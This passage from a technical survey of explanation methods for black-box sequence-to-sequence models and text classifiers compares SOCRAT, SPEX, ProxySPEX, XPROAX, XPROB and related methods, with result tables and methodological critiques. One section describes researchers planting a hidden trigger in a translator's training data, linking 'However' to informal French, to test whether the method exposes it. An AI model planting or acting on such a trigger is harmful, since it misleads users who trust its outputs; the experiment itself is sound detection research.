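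Whatever the value of *K*, each word can join only one group, even if it is related to words in several. In an invented example, "The dancer said that she was tired" is translated as "La danseuse a dit qu'elle était fatiguée". The word "she" may be the reason for both "danseuse" and "fatiguée". If the two halves of the sentence form separate groups and "she" joins the second, the explanation will show "danseuse" without "she". A reader looking for gender bias might then attribute the feminine "danseuse" to bias in the translator rather than to "she".

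Merging the groups would restore the link, but it would also put nearly the whole sentence in one group. A simpler solution is to print the heaviest cut edges next to the groups. This needs no further queries, because the coefficients are already available, and it would show the reader dependences that the partition had hidden.

### Interactions between input tokens

Input words in the same group don't necessarily interact, since SOCRAT's regression only adds up the effects of single words. An interaction is a set of input tokens whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately attribute the review's positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, although it comes from their combination.

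The table shows invented scores from a sentiment classifier as the two words are masked, along with the closest fit a purely additive model can achieve.

| Words kept | Classifier's score | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 3 | 1.5 |
| "never" only | −1 | 0.5 |
| "fails" only | −1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | −0.5 |

The additive model gives each word a weight of +1 and gets the sign wrong in three of the four rows. To represent the joint effect, SPEX uses a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones:

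$$f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{m\cdot k}F(k).$$

The mask *m* is a vector recording which tokens are present. For a set of tokens *k*, *m·k* counts how many of them remain. The term for a set changes sign whenever one of its tokens is masked. In the example, the constant term is 0.5, each single word has a coefficient of −0.5, and the pair has a coefficient of 1.5. The pair accounts for 82% of the variation in the scores.

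### How SPEX finds interactions

An input of 100 tokens has about 79 million sets of up to five tokens, so testing every set is impractical. Earlier methods for measuring interactions rarely went beyond 20 tokens. SPEX handles about 1,000 tokens by assuming that only a few sets, all of them small, have large coefficients.

SPEX begins with a designed collection of masks. With 256 masks, a fast Fourier transform produces 256 sums, each combining the coefficients of a huge number of token sets. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the queries with certain tokens switched from masked to unmasked or vice versa. Each repeat reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched tokens, and the resulting pattern of signs identifies the set.

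Other small coefficients and irregularities in the model's answers can flip some of the signs. Kang and colleagues therefore chose the changes using an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication that can recover a message even if some of its digits arrive wrong. After SPEX identifies a large coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from all the sums, which may isolate another for the next round.

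The number of queries grows slowly with input length but is large even for short inputs. For inputs of 93 to 215 tokens, the main experiments used three collections of 256 masks with 41 versions of each, or 31,488 queries. Inputs of 974 to 1,992 tokens needed 43,008. The smallest setting Kang and colleagues tried used a sixteenth as many queries (2,688 for the longest inputs) but gave less accurate results. SOCRAT used at most 100 queries per explanation.

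Kang and colleagues tested how well each method's surrogate predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. They used a small classifier for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The score is R², the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate reproduces. The last column shows the best result from a method that tests every pair of tokens, which was feasible only for shorter inputs.

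| Dataset | Input length | SPEX | LIME | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

Interactions clearly matter in all three datasets, although the gain is small for some of the long inputs. The additive form seems to be the main limitation of LIME, more than the masks used to fit it. LIME gives more weight to masks that keep most of the input, while a typical test mask removes about half. But Banzhaf values, another additive method, use the same kind of random masks for fitting as for testing and did no better than LIME on most of these inputs. The test can't show how the model behaves with small changes to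 natural text, which SOCRAT was designed to explain.

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three labelled sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX matched the labels better than the other interaction methods did, and needed fewer queries.

Kang and colleagues also examined a trick version of the trolley problem, a familiar moral puzzle. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words recall the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that instead, though the interaction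 alone doesn't confirm this.

A test on another model, Llama-3.2-3B, is more convincing. This model also usually failed the puzzle, and SPEX attributed part of the failure to words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Although that sentence should make the correct answer easier to reach, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8% when Kang and colleagues removed it, consistent with SPEX's attribution.

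### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed by using the fact that when a set of tokens has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. For examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one token at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining set was also among those with the largest coefficients. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because removing the only token from a one-token set leaves the empty set, which counts as a success whenever its coefficient, the constant term, is large.

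ProxySPEX queries the model with ordinary random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree first splits the data by whether one token is present, then splits each part by another token, so it builds larger interactions from smaller ones. The trees take very little compute to evaluate, and ProxySPEX can calculate their Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set.

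Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. For 100 tokens, their experiments work out to about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. Including the time to train the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast for a small sentiment classifier and five times as fast for a larger image-and-text model. It also predicted masked outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the additive regression that ContextCite uses. With the same limited number of queries, SPEX often did worse than LASSO.

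The saving depends on this regularity. Butler and colleagues constructed a function from ten random sets of five tokens, with no effects from smaller sets, and the trees learned it poorly. Real models may contain a few such interactions, for example when a safety rule applies only if several phrases occur together. The method's R² on new masks can help detect such failures, but missing one interaction might hardly lower it.

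### How interactions differ from groups

SPEX and ProxySPEX explain a single number, such as the probability of the original answer. Their sets contain only input tokens, while SOCRAT's groups connect input tokens to output tokens. SPEX and ProxySPEX sets can also overlap, so "never" can interact with "fails" and separately with another word. A partition allows each token in only one group, which hides one of the roles of "she".

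A positive interaction means the tokens contribute more together than separately, and a negative one often indicates redundancy. In a picture of a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog. Two sentences that contain the same fact should also have a negative interaction.

Including interactions makes an explanation longer and harder to understand. For film reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, SPEX's surrogate had 86 terms on average, and both teams acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret. Explaining a translation would require a separate list of terms for each output word. The lists could share queries, since SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, but someone would still have to summarise them.

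SPEX also can't use SOCRAT's altered sentences, because it needs exact control over which words remain, and an autoencoder doesn't offer that. ProxySPEX can use them, because its trees can be fitted to any collection of presence vectors. For a sentence of nine tokens, it would use between 57 and 228 queries, about as many as SOCRAT already uses. The trees could then show whether "dancer" and "charming" affect "danseuse" separately or only in combination, if the autoencoder produces enough sentences with one word and not the other.

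## What SOCRAT showed on pronunciation, translation and dialogue

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* applies SOCRAT to a dictionary, several translators and a chatbot. Only the dictionary experiment produced a score. In the others, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained individual outputs and judged whether the explanations made sense.

| Experiment | Source of altered inputs | Number per explanation | Available check |
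|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation dictionary | Real words with similar spelling | Varied | 100 hand-made alignments |
| Three English–German translators | Autoencoder | 100 | Attention weights, for one translator |
| Film-dialogue chatbot | Autoencoder | 50 | Attention weights |
| Translator with a planted bias | Autoencoder | 50 | The planted link, attention weights, one further translation |
| Gender in English–French translation | Autoencoder | Not reported | A plural sentence for comparison |

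### Recovering pronunciations

The first black box was the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists about 130,000 words with their phonemes. The input tokens are letters and the output tokens are phonemes. The entry for "vowels" is V, AW1, AH0, L, Z, where the digits mark stress. Several letters can share one phoneme, and the same letter can sound different in different words.

To explain an entry, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew random words from the dictionary within an edit distance of two, meaning at most two single-letter changes away. The neighbours of "vowels" would include "towels" and "bowels", which are pronounced the same except for the first phoneme. Comparing the words links the letter "v" to the phoneme V.

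They picked 100 entries at random, marked by hand which letters go with which phonemes, and checked whether SOCRAT recovered these links. They repeated the test five times with different numbers of altered words. They measured alignment error rate, which combines wrong and missed links into one number, with 0 for a perfect match. With robust partitioning, SOCRAT came close to an existing word-alignment program. SOCRAT's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a version of the program trained on the full dictionary.

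This is a good result for a method that explains each word using only its neighbours. Grouping may also have put SOCRAT at a disadvantage. If it groups the "b" and both "o"s of "boolean" with the sounds B and UW0, and every letter-sound pair in the group counts as a link, three of the six links are wrong.

But the hand alignments record which letters correspond to which sounds, and a sound can also depend on letters it doesn't correspond to. Removing the "e" from "made" gives "mad" and changes the vowel from EY1 to AE1, so the dictionary's output depends on the "e". A person would normally align EY1 with the "a" alone, so a method that correctly detected the effect of the "e" could score lower for it.

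The more serious limitation is that this test did not use the autoencoder. Every altered input was a real word with a small, known difference in spelling. The result is evidence that SOCRAT's regression and grouping work when the altered inputs are good, but not that an autoencoder can produce such inputs for sentences.

### Three translators of one sentence

The translation experiment compared Microsoft's Azure service, a small neural translator built with the OpenNMT library, and a native German speaker. Each translated "Students said they looked forward to his class" differently. SOCRAT's explanations still divided the sentence in mostly the same way, around its two phrases, and each ranked the group containing the subject first.

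The agreement could mean that SOCRAT found a structure that all three translators followed. It could also come from the autoencoder, because all three seem to have received the same English variations. In the fifteen variations published in the supplement to *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, "forward" never appears without "looked". If the full batches had the same pattern, the regression would have had limited evidence for separating the two words for any of the translators. Drawing a new batch of variations for each translator would show how much of the agreement remains.

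### Attention weights as a reference

Of the three translators, only OpenNMT had attention weights available. For another sentence, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola grouped these weights by co-clustering and compared the groups with SOCRAT's. They report that the overall structure agreed, although SOCRAT was more conservative in linking the function words "to" and "for". They describe the comparison as qualitative only and give no measure of the agreement. The translation contained a placeholder for an unknown word, which SOCRAT traced to "appeals".

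Even perfect agreement would be hard to interpret, because researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) argues that attention does not work as a word alignment, at least not the kind used in older translation systems. Attention could still explain the output, since an explanation need not be an alignment. It matters more whether the model would have produced the same word with different attention weights.

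Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested this in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, using a German–English translator built with the same library as SOCRAT's and with the same number and size of layers. They changed the attention weights for one output word at a time and recorded whether the translator still chose that word.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
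|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above works | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |

If a translation model produces the same word when its attention is moved to a different part of the sentence, the original weights can't be the only explanation of that word. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain a translation. They also found a large difference between types of word. For 79% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, all three alternative weightings changed the output. Testing more alternatives could lower this share, but attention seems to be a much better guide to content words than to function words.

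That makes the link to "appeals" more convincing, if the attention weights also pointed to it. It also makes the disagreement over "to" and "for" less worrying, because these words usually translate into German function words, and attention is a poor standard for those.

Most newer translators are Transformers, which use many sets of attention weights in several layers. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that many output words in such a translator attended mainly to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. These and similar cases made up about 61% of the alignment errors in the best layer. The vectors that the model took from these positions were close to zero, so they added almost no information from the source sentence. The translator did this when it could predict a word from what it had already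 written, such as "gentlemen" after "ladies and". The weights were therefore bad alignments but still informative about the model. Understanding them also required the size of the vectors, which a comparison of only the weights with SOCRAT's coefficients would miss.

The wider debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text classifiers. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out attention as one possible explanation. Shickel and Rashidi also cite a warning from Pruthi and colleagues, who kept a model from attending to crucial words without reducing its accuracy. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that attention is a partial signal that researchers should test by intervening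 in the model.

That seems the most reasonable position, but *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says the value of attention as evidence is still contested. Results also vary between tasks. *ICE* (2026) scored explanations by a win rate and counted anything below 50% as misleading. For the small language model GPT-2, attention scored 44% on one dataset and 71% on another. The scores also depended on whether the test deleted words or replaced them with other text.

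### A deliberately weak chatbot

To test whether SOCRAT could reveal a flawed model, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a chatbot on about 14 million two-line exchanges from film subtitles. They limited it to two layers and did not tune its settings. Most of its answers were short and repetitive, but a few looked sensible, such as "No, thanks" to "Can I get you two a cocktail?" and "I don't know" to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?"

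They explained the second of these answers and found that little besides "What" and "you" influenced it. They inferred that the chatbot had probably memorised a connection between question words and stock answers, and report that its attention weights confirmed this.

"What" and "you" could also have high coefficients because the autoencoder rarely replaced them. If the chatbot replied "I don't know" to nearly all 50 altered questions, its answer depended on almost nothing in the input. Without an intercept, the regression would then give high coefficients to whichever input words were usually present. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report how often the answer changed. Asking ten questions with "What" and ten without it would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, most of the question did not affect the chatbot's answer, which is the main practical finding.

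### A planted link between "However" and "tu"

The best evidence on sentences comes from a translation model with a known defect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added "However" to the beginning of the English translations of informal French sentences, such as those containing "tu" (the informal "you"). They mixed about 6,000 of these altered pairs with a million others whose English did not contain "however". The altered pairs made up 0.6% of the data, but "However" appeared only with informal French.

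The resulting translator turned "However, you might think this is good" into a clumsy French sentence beginning "Tu peux penser". SOCRAT found that "tu" and "peux" depended strongly on "However", which should not affect either word grammatically. It found that a second "tu", later in the sentence, did not depend on "you". The attention weights also pointed to "However". When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed "However", the translator switched to formal French. This test is more convincing than the attention weights because it changes one word and produces the predicted effect.

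The experiment shows that latent perturbation can expose a planted link, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary. A much simpler method would have worked. The English sentence has seven words, so deleting each in turn takes seven queries, and deleting "However" leaves a well-formed sentence.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also knew what they were looking for and chose the sentence accordingly. They do not report how often SOCRAT would find the link in other sentences, or whether it would find a similar link for a translator trained on clean data. Without these results, readers cannot estimate how many biases the method would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

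The paper does not explain how it handles repeated tokens, such as the two copies of "tu". The published regression records only whether a token appears, so identical tokens should have identical coefficients. The program may have distinguished the two copies by the capital letter in the first "Tu".

### Gender in a commercial translator

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then looked for real biases in Azure's English–French translations. They wrote simple sentences that leave a person's gender open in English but require a choice in French. They report that Azure tended to use masculine forms for doctors, professors and people described as smart or talented, and feminine forms for dancers and people described as charming or compassionate. They give no counts, so the strength of these tendencies is unclear.

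Besides linking "charming" to "danseuse" in the running example, the explanations strongly connected "doctor" to "ce", the masculine form of "this". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think grammar explains neither connection. They are right about "charming", because a French adjective doesn't determine the gender of its noun. The connection between "doctor" and "ce" is weaker evidence of bias, because Azure translated "doctor" as "médecin", which is traditionally a masculine noun even when the doctor is a woman, and "ce" agrees with it.

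For comparison, they explained a plural sentence whose French translation did not require a choice of gender. The connections between words in different parts of that sentence were much weaker. This supports their interpretation, but a single sentence with different words is a limited control.

Nobody outside Microsoft knew which words Azure relied on, so there was no correct answer to compare with. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could still have tested the link from "charming" by varying only the adjective, but they report such a follow-up check only for "However".

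### How to test the autoencoder's contribution

None of the sentence experiments compares the autoencoder with another way of altering sentences. No later published work appears to make that comparison, replicate the experiments, or compare SOCRAT directly with a later method. Shickel and Rashidi's survey describes SOCRAT but doesn't report a new test. Monteiro Paes and colleagues called research on perturbation-based explanations of generated text scarce, and compared their own method with PartitionSHAP and a version of LIME, which they considered the most relevant.

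A suitable test would change only the source of the altered sentences and keep the translator, number of queries, regression and grouping the same. One batch could come from the autoencoder, another from random deletion, and a third from a language model that replaces individual words. All three should keep the same number of original words on average, because otherwise a method might score better only by staying closer to the original sentence.

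Researchers could test each method against known answers by training translators to link dozens of trigger words to particular outputs. They could include some triggers whose deletion leaves broken English, and measure how often each method ranks the trigger first. Running the same sentences through a translator trained without the links would give the rate of false alarms. If the autoencoder found more triggers than the other methods at the same false-alarm rate, the improvement would have to come from the sentences it generates.

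Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, propose a similar approach for language models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one decisive word, such as a "loving" or a "strict" grandmother. They knew of no comprehensive benchmark of this kind. They also warn that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation directly, apart from its effect on the model's output. This matters for an autoencoder, which often changes sentence length.

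*ReAGent* (2024) scores the importance of input words to a language model by replacing some of them and measuring how the probability of the next word changes. A small comparison in the paper varies only the source of the replacements. When explaining GPT-2, the method needed 244 steps on average with replacements proposed by another language model and 4,041 with random words from the vocabulary. The language model's realistic replacements scored higher on one measure of faithfulness (2.36 against 1.95) but lower on the other (2.27 against 5.58), so it is unclear whether they made the explanations better.

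## Latent perturbation for classifiers, and whether realistic samples help

Several methods kept SOCRAT's idea of perturbing a latent code but applied it to classifiers. A classifier returns a single label, so explaining it doesn't require a coefficient for every pair of tokens or a division of the tokens into groups. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the codes to decode.

### Random and genetic search

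XSPELLS explains the labels of short texts such as tweets and reviews. It encodes the text, draws other codes at random from the latent space (usually 600), and keeps those nearest to the original (usually 200). It then decodes these, has the classifier label the resulting sentences, and fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the numbers in the code. The reader sees five sentences from the same branch of the tree as the original text, five nearby sentences with a different label (counterexamples), and the most frequent words in each set.

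Keeping the nearest third of the codes does little to make the sample local. Suppose the codes have 128 dimensions and both the original code and the random ones follow the standard Gaussian prior. The average distance from the original code to a random one is then about 16, and the 200 nearest of 600 would lie roughly 13.5 to 15.6 away. SOCRAT avoids this problem by drawing its noise around the sentence's own code.

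The sentences XSPELLS generates are often only loosely related to the input. For the review "the desserts were very bland", its output included "the only real german food" and "great hotel at this". The published example also lists "within", "num" and "days" as the most frequent words, but none of these appear in the sentences shown. The same words and frequencies appear in *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) as part of the explanation of a different review. The list is therefore probably a copying error and shouldn't count against XSPELLS.

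In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) present ABELE, a method designed for image classifiers. ABELE replaces random draws with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of codes and keeps the best. It looks for codes close to the original, some with the same label and some with a different one. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, and discards any code that the autoencoder's discriminator gives less than a 0.5 chance of being valid.

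Like XSPELLS, ABELE fits a decision tree to the codes and uses the tree to pick examples and counterexamples. It also produces a map of the image by subtracting each example with the same label from the original and taking the median difference at every pixel. Areas with small differences stay nearly the same across the examples, which suggests that they matter to the label.

### Searching between counterexamples with XPROAX

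XPROAX, which the 2023 paper calls XPROA, starts from real texts. It finds the 20 texts in a collection that have the opposite label and whose codes are nearest to the input's. These serve as landmarks. XPROAX then repeats two steps:

1. It draws two landmarks at random, decodes a series of points on the line between them, and has the classifier label the results.
2. From each point that still has the opposite label, it moves in steps towards the code of the input and decodes the points on the way.

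The nearest counterexamples found in the second step become the landmarks for the next round, so the search gradually moves closer to the input. It stops when it finds no closer counterexample or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. XPROAX then removes duplicates and keeps the closest texts with each label, up to 400 in total.

The correct formula for the points between two codes $z_p$ and $z_q$ is

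$$z_i=z_p+\frac{i}{s+1}\,(z_q-z_p),\qquad i=0,1,\ldots,s.$$

The published formula has $z_p-z_q$ in the brackets, so it steps away from the second code. With *s* = 10, $z_p$ = 0 and $z_q$ = 11, the correct version gives 0, 1, 2, …, 10, while the printed one gives 0, −1, −2, …, −10. The error is probably only in the text, because stepping away from the input would be unlikely to produce variations as close as "the desserts were very very bland".

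The search needs many queries. With 20 landmarks and *s* = 10, one round can decode up to about 2,600 texts, compared with SOCRAT's 100, although many will be duplicates. Cai and colleagues assume unlimited access to the classifier, which is reasonable for a company testing its own model but not for someone paying for each query.

XPROAX fits a linear surrogate to the words of the generated texts, giving more weight to texts closer to the input. The surrogate includes words that the decoder added, which SOCRAT's presence vector leaves out, so it can give "bland" and "good" separate weights even though only "bland" was in the original review. SOCRAT could use the same approach to distinguish "The dancer is lovely" from "The dancer is famous", but it would then have more coefficients to estimate.

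Adding words to a text can reveal errors that deletion would miss. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, labelled the review "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. Both LIME and XPROAX identified "worth" as the main reason, which suggests that the classifier had trouble with negation. XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which wasn't in the review. Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the label, so in this sentence the classifier could handle negation written as "not" but ignored the contraction.

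In another case, XPROAX gave negative weights to "sausage" and "rooms" when explaining the review about bland desserts. The classifier gave "the desserts were very good" a 0.91 probability of being positive but gave "the rooms were very good" only 0.56, and it labelled the same sentence about sausage as negative. Cai and colleagues found that both words were rare in the training data and appeared mostly in negative reviews, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat these neutral words as signs of a negative review.

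### Editing with word counts in XPROB

XPROB produces similar texts without an autoencoder. It starts from 80 real texts with the opposite label that share distinctive words with the input, and inserts the input's words into them one at a time. For each word *w*, it chooses the position with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=P(w\mid\text{word before})\;P(w\mid\text{word after})\;e^{-m}.$$

Here *m* is the number of existing words that *w* replaces, and *m* = 0 means an insertion. XPROB estimates the probabilities by counting texts in its collection. For example, the probability of "bland" after "were" is the number of texts that contain "were bland" divided by the number that contain "were". A word pair that never occurs gets a tiny probability instead of zero.

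Suppose XPROB has to add "bland" to "the desserts were good." using a collection of 20,000 texts. In this invented example, "bland" follows "were" in 0.5% of the texts containing "were", and precedes a full stop in 0.2% of the texts containing one. Replacing "good" then scores 0.005 × 0.002 / *e*, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Inserting "bland" after "good" avoids the penalty of dividing by *e*, but if "good bland" never occurs in the collection, the score is only about 10⁻⁷. XPROB therefore replaces "good", producing "the desserts were bland."

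Looking at only one word on each side keeps the method simple but often breaks the grammar. For example, XPROB generated "desserts were the very bland" and "great fresh food, friendly service, bland and were the desserts to go". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that XPROAX generates more realistic texts.

### How the methods compare

In 2024, Cai and colleagues compared all five methods on short reviews from Amazon and Yelp. The classifiers were BERT, a pretrained language model that they adapted to the task, and an LSTM, a smaller network that reads one word at a time. Every method that needed an autoencoder used the same DAAE, so differences between these methods come from the rest of the procedure.

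The main test again measures how far the classifier's confidence drops after masking the supporting words and inserting the opposing ones. The table shows the average drop in two of the four settings, and the time taken to explain BERT's prediction for one Amazon review.

| Method | Source of altered texts | Amazon, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Word deletion | 0.346 | 0.506 | 0.16 |
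| XSPELLS | Random codes | 0.096 | 0.288 | 11.9 |
| ABELE | Genetic search over codes | 0.358 | 0.448 | 364 |
| XPROAX | Interpolated codes | 0.583 | 0.827 | 9.0 |
| XPROB | Edits based on word counts | 0.584 | 0.822 | 1.0 |

XPROAX and XPROB are practically tied, and both are far ahead of the others. XPROB is about nine times as fast as XPROAX because it doesn't run a neural network to generate text. It also needs less data. Its confidence drop on the Amazon LSTM was 0.543 with a collection of 5,000 texts and 0.593 with 80,000, while the DAAE was trained on 200,000.

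Cai and colleagues adapted ABELE for this comparison by putting its genetic algorithm into XPROAX. They kept the rest of XPROAX, including the linear surrogate, so the gap between the two methods reflects only the search. The genetic algorithm tended to converge on a single text. For the dessert review, all five of ABELE's examples were identical to the input, and four of its five counterexamples were "the desserts were very good either". A surrogate fitted to such a narrow set learns little about the other words.

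XSPELLS had perfect fidelity (its decision tree always agreed with the classifier on the generated texts), but its explanations did worst in the main test. A deep enough tree can separate almost any set of examples, so perfect agreement is weak evidence that the tree has found the reasons for a label. The R² scores of the linear surrogates have a related weakness, because each method is scored on the texts it generated itself. For BERT on Amazon, XPROAX scored 0.878 and LIME scored 0.694, but the difference could come from a better surrogate or from texts that are easier to fit.

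### What the confidence test rewards

Most of these methods have an advantage over LIME because they can insert new words, while LIME can at most repeat words already in the review. To lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction for "the desserts were very bland", LIME can mask "bland", but XPROAX can also insert "good". Cai and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but point out that XSPELLS and ABELE can also insert words and still did much worse than XPROAX.

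The 2021 paper includes a better control, a baseline that removes up to three random words and inserts a random word that the classifier strongly associates with the opposite label. Across four combinations of dataset and classifier, the baseline lowered confidence by 0.136 to 0.287, compared with 0.506 to 0.825 for XPROAX. Inserting an emotive word therefore does not fully explain XPROAX's results. XSPELLS did worse than the baseline in all four cases.

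However, the control doesn't show how much of XPROAX's lead over LIME comes from insertion, because in that experiment XPROAX also chose a likely position for each new word, while LIME's words went in at random positions. The drop from masking alone would be the fairest comparison with LIME, since every method would then have to choose from the same words, but none of the three papers reports it.

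The test also depends on the scale of the weights, because it acts only on words with weights above 0.1 or below -0.1. XSPELLS gives word frequencies instead of weights, and these are often smaller than 0.1. In its explanation of one Amazon review, "excellent" had a frequency of 0.114, but every other word listed was below 0.1. If the same cut-off applied to XSPELLS, the test may have made very few changes when scoring it. ABELE's weights are also small, so its score may be worse for the same reason.

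### Stability across similar texts

Another test checks whether similar texts get similar explanations. Cai and colleagues combined 20 adjectives with 10 nouns and put each pair into five templates, such as "great soup", "The soup is great" and "This is a very great soup". The classifier's output hardly varied within each set of five, so the weights of the adjective and noun shouldn't vary much either. The table gives the average size of the weights and their standard deviation within a set. The last column, from the 2023 paper, shows how similar the pairs of weights were across the five texts, with a maximum of 1.

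| Method | Adjective: weight | Adjective: deviation | Noun: weight | Noun: deviation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPROB | 0.551 | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.888 |
| ABELE | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.863 |
| LIME | 0.441 | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.819 |
| XPROAX | 0.441 | 0.148 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.776 |

XPROB was the most stable overall. ABELE had the smallest deviation for adjectives, but only because its weights were so small. Relative to the average weight, the deviation was 45% for ABELE, 34% for XPROAX, 25% for LIME and 15% for XPROB.

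XPROAX was less stable than LIME, which does not use a generator. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the variety of XPROAX's generated texts, which introduce many new words into the surrogate. This instability is a drawback when comparing explanations of similar reviews. The test omitted XSPELLS because it doesn't consistently score the input's own words.

### The out-of-distribution argument

The usual argument for realistic samples is that fragments such as "movie bad" lie outside the distribution of the classifier's training texts, so its output on them may depend on arbitrary factors such as the network's random initial weights. An explainer that queries the classifier on fragments will attribute the effects of these factors to the deleted words.

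Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) develop this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs also reflect the model's initial weights. They compared five ways of removing words and found that some produce less familiar inputs than others. Their main remedy is to include texts with missing words in the classifier's training. This makes deletion a fair test without any generator, but only the model's developer can do it, so an outsider explaining a finished black box has to change the samples instead.

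Their experiments also suggest that unrealistic inputs are only part of the problem, and that how an explainer searches for important words matters too. They compared several search methods, including LIME, on six text-classification datasets, and only a local search they had designed themselves consistently did better than a random search.

Keeping unrealistic samples is also reasonable, because realistic ones tend to change related words together, as SOCRAT's do, which hides the effect of each word. Deleting each word separately reveals its effect, even if the text is odd. The best choice depends on the purpose. Someone checking for a hidden rule in the classifier may need unusual inputs to isolate it, while someone asking why customers' reviews receive certain labels should care more about ordinary text.

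In one example from the 2021 paper, the classifier was completely confident that "horrible food" was negative, but LIME gave "horrible" a weight of only 0.04, while XPROAX gave it 0.45. Cai and colleagues regard LIME's weight as a failure and suggest that the text was too short to provide enough samples. But a two-word text has only three possible deletions, so more samples would not have helped. The classifier probably still labelled "food" on its own as negative. If so, LIME correctly found that deleting "horrible" changes little, and XPROAX correctly found that replacing it with a word like "great" changes a lot.

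### Evidence from masked language models

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested realistic replacements more directly in *Double Trouble*. They studied input marginalisation, which scores a word by replacing it with alternatives from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. The method averages the resulting change in the classifier's output, weighting each alternative by its probability. Across three datasets and six measures, they found no evidence that this was better than deleting one word at a time.

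One reason is that BERT often proposes the original word. Suppose it gives the original a probability of 0.95, and every alternative would lower the classifier's score by 0.6. The average change is only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so a predictable word gets a score near zero even when the classifier relies on it. SOCRAT has a milder problem when its autoencoder usually decodes to the original sentence. The duplicates leave less evidence about each word, but they don't automatically shrink its coefficient, because the regression compares samples that contain the word with samples that don't.

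The other reason is that deleting a single word rarely harms a classifier's accuracy much, so the remaining text may be familiar enough without repair. LIME, by contrast, deletes many words at once. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps with plausible words, LIME's explanations consistently improved on several measures that involve retraining the classifier after removing the words marked as important. Realistic text seems to help more when a method changes a large part of the input.

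Pham and colleagues also found that a common test was biased. Earlier work had supported input marginalisation with a test that used BERT to replace the words marked as important, so BERT influenced both the explanations and their evaluation. The confidence test for XPROAX has a similar problem, because it gives higher scores to methods that propose the kind of edit XPROAX makes.

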